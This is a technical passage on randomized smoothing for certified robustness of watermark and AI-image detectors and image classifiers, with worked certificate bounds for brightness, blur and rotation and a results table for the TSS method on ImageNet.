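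The smoothed detector also resisted deliberate attacks better than the original. One attacker saw only the detector's yes-or-no answers and adjusted the image accordingly. This attacker needed larger perturbations to hide the watermark from the smoothed detector than from the original. The same attack forged watermarks that the original detector accepted, but failed against the smoothed one at the usual threshold of 0.83. Jiang and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.63, or 19 matching bits out of 30, to make forgery possible. Against attackers who knew the decoder and could simulate the smoothing, both detectors had error rates near zero for small perturbations, and the smoothed one did better once the perturbations exceeded a certain size.

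One reason for this is that a certificate has to cover the worst direction, while ordinary damage mostly points elsewhere. Compression at 30 dB changes a 128 by 128 picture by 7 in l2 norm. If that change pointed in a random direction, its length along any particular line would be only about 7/√49,152 = 0.03. A linear detector responds only to the change along its weights, so this damage would affect it no more than a worst-case change of length 0.03, a tenth of the certifiable limit. But compression isn't random. It removes fine detail first, so it can do much more harm to a detector that depends on such detail. *DailyBench* suggests that JPEG compression suppresses the fine traces that many AI-image detectors rely on.

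Li reports a similar gap of 16 to 32 percentage points for the network-intrusion detector, but counts survival only among inputs the detector originally classified correctly. The smoothed model was right on 79% of inputs in one dataset and 88% in the other. Multiplying the survival rates by these shares reduces the gap to roughly 5 to 18 points.

Some of Li's attacks could exceed the largest radius that can be certified. A change of 0.15 in each of 14 features has an l2 norm of 0.56, while 200 noisy copies at σ = 0.25 can certify at most 0.46. At that attack budget, smoothing lowered the attack's success rate from about 19% to 8.6% on that dataset. But the attacks were designed against a different model, so an attacker who targeted the smoothed detector directly would probably do better.

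### Certifying rotation, blur and brightness directly

Rotations and brightness changes are large in l2 norm, but a single number describes each one. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses this to certify image classifiers against the transformations themselves. Its method, transformation-specific smoothing, replaces the noisy copies of the image with randomly transformed ones.

For brightness changes, the classifier takes a vote over copies of the picture, each brightened or darkened by a single random amount with standard deviation σ. An attacker who adds b to every value shifts the centre of these random amounts by b. The smoothing theorem then applies in one dimension, and the prediction cannot change when |b| is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, this covers any shift up to 0.46. A shift of 0.4 on a 224 by 224 colour picture has an l2 norm of 155, but the certificate doesn't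 depend on the number of pixels. The argument requires that no value is clipped at black or white, because a later brightness change cannot restore clipped values.

Blur works in a similar way because two Gaussian blurs in succession equal one wider blur, whose squared width is the sum of the two. A squared width can't be negative, and Li and colleagues found that random widths from an exponential distribution give better certificates than Gaussian ones. If the squared widths have mean m and a share p of the copies agree, the attacker can add any squared width below

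m·ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

For p = 0.99 this is 3.9m. The derivation follows the smoothing proof, with a different worst-case region.

Rotation is harder. A program that rotates a picture has to estimate new pixel values by blending neighbouring ones, so two rotations in succession do not give exactly the same picture as one. Li and colleagues return to the l2 norm to deal with this:

1. Rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles (556 on CIFAR-10).
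2. Calculate an upper bound M on the l2 distance from any rotation in the allowed range to the nearest of these samples.
3. Add noise to each sample and check that its certified l2 radius is above M, with the same answer every time.

The small balls together cover every rotation in the range, although the most rotated pictures lie far from the original. Certifying an ImageNet picture usually took between 200 and 2,000 seconds because the method checks hundreds of balls.

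The table gives results on 500 ImageNet images. The ordinary classifier classified 74.4% of them correctly before any attack. The last two columns show accuracy under the stronger attacks tested.

| Transformation | Certified accuracy | TSS under attack | Ordinary classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
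| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Movement, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Change of size, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness changes and blur, the certified accuracy is close to the measured accuracy and far above the ordinary classifier's. For rotation, the certificates bring little practical benefit. For resizing, the ordinary classifier withstood the attacks better than the certified one, because the certified model had lost more accuracy on unaltered images than its added stability could make up for.

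Each certificate covers only its own transformation, carried out exactly. Li and colleagues also certified a combination of rotation up to 30°, brightness changes up to 20% and any further change of l2 norm up to 0.05, with a certified accuracy of 26.6%. Saving a 224 by 224 colour picture with the usual 256 brightness levels introduces a rounding error of about 0.44, well above that 0.05 limit. An attacker who uploads a rotated picture as an ordinary file is therefore outside the guarantee, unless the certificate treats the rounding separately.

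*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* applies this approach to watermark detectors. It treats an attack as a combination of changes to pixel values and pixel positions, and derives a guarantee for each.

The main difficulty for detectors in general is that the transformation must leave the evidence intact. A dog is still recognisable after a blur six pixels wide, so a classifier can keep half its accuracy. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* suggests that the traces of diffusion models lie mainly in fine detail, which compression damages. If a transformation removes these traces, a vote over transformed copies of the picture cannot recover them.
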